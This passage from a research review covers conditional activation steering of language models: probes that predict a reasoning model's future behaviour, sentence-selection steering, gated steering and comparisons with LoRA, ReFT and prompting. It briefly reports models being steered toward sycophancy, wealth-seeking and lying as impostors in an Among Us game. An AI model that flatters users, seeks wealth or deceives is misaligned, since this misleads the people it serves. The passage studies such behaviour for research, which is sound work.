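The methods so far mostly respond to what the activations show now. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) aim to act on what the model is going to do. Reasoning models often reach different decisions when they answer the same prompt several times. The researchers stopped responses after each sentence and had the model finish each partial response ten times, to measure how often it showed a given behaviour. They then trained a probe to predict that rate from the activations.

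The probes predicted the more likely outcome with 64–91% accuracy. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour is already visible, were much worse at predicting the behaviour during the reasoning. So an activation pattern that marks refusal in finished text is a poor guide to whether a model is about to refuse, yet steering vectors usually come from finished text.

The method steers by generating several candidates for the next sentence and keeping the one with the best predicted outcome. It doesn't change the activations, so the unsteered model could have written each sentence. In a refusal test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied with 70% of the requests without steering, 29% when steered toward refusing and 90% when steered toward complying.

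In that model, the method was about as strong as activation steering and did less damage to the text. Perplexity, which is higher for less natural text, rose in only 1 of 12 steering conditions, compared with 9 of 12 for activation steering. Activation steering was usually stronger in QwQ-32B. In gpt-oss-20b, it was stronger for three of six behaviours but broke nearly all the answers for the other three. When the researchers instead steered gpt-oss-20b toward seeking wealth by choosing sentences, 18% of its answers no longer followed the required format.

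Steering can improve a model's text without improving its judgement about when to act. In the sycophancy test, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and human readers had agreed in every case that they were. Steering cut the share of answers that sided with the poster from 70% to 14% in the DeepSeek model. A model that told every poster they were wrong would score even better, so the test also needs posts from people who were in the right.

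### What a gate can detect

Ability benchmarks have the same gap. MMLU questions give a model nothing to hide, so a good score shows that the threshold leaves neutral text alone, but not that it triggers steering only when honesty is called for. The honesty classifier responds to activations typical of a model deflecting blame. An assistant keeping a surprise party secret is also withholding something and may have similar activations. If so, the threshold would trigger steering even though it should stay off. The impostors in *Among Us* are a possible example, since target steering had a strong effect on them even though the game allows lying.

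A gate can still greatly reduce side effects. In the earlier toy case, steering raised refusals of 950 harmless requests from about 17 to 255. If a gate opened for a random 5% of those requests, the total would be only about 29. But a detector's errors aren't random, because it is most likely to be wrong about harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, and the model may already be close to refusing those. The detector also misses some dangerous requests, which then get no steering.

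Hsu and colleagues tested a gated method called DSAS, which multiplies a fixed strength by a detector's output. With their main type of vector, its average accuracy was within three points of ordinary fixed steering in every model. The comparison measured only how often models performed the target task, and not whether steering left responses to other requests unchanged, so it doesn't show that gates are useless.

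To find the source of an error, a researcher should record whether the gate opened as well as what the model did. If the model reveals the party while the gate is open, the detector may need better examples. If the gate was closed, steering didn't cause the error.

### Comparisons with prompting and training

Prompting and training also let a model respond to context, so they are alternatives to conditional steering. Hsu and colleagues compared their method with LoRA and ReFT, which train small additions to a model's weights and activations, respectively. The table gives average accuracy on ten tasks.

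| Model | Learned strength | LoRA | ReFT | Fixed strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.3 | 78.8 | 76.8 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.4 | 77.9 | 84.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 82.9 | 73.7 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.3 | 62.4 | 65.1 | 52.5 |

The learned strengths did best in all but the smallest model. Every method had the same ten example answers, but the steering methods also used up to 200 labelled prompts to find their directions, so the training methods had less information.

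Prompting did better when it spelled out the trait. Wang and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B toward four social motives, such as competitiveness and concern for total welfare, in a game about dividing money. Their better version raised the scores by an average of 292% over no steering, compared with 272% for a prompt that named the motive and 460% for one that also described how such a person decides. They treat the last prompt as an artificial upper bound because it gives away the criteria. An operator would be free to write such a prompt, though, so for practical purposes it is a fair competitor. (The percentages are large because two of the motives started from scores below 0.1.)

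Jafari and colleagues report that their method beat prompting on AxBench in all six models they tested. The concept appeared more strongly in every model, but the score for following the user's instruction fell in five. In Gemma-2-2B, the concept score rose from 0.74 to 1.42 while the instruction score fell from 1.77 to 1.47. Some of the gain could therefore come from literal transfer, which can raise an AxBench score. On PersonalityBench, where the concept is a personality trait, their method and prompting scored within 0.05 points of each other on a five-point scale.

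A prompt can also state the exception, such as by telling an assistant to be candid about faults but to keep harmless secrets. To compare the two methods, researchers could give that prompt to one copy of a model and apply conditional honesty steering to another, then ask both the tenant's question about damp and the guest's question about dinner.
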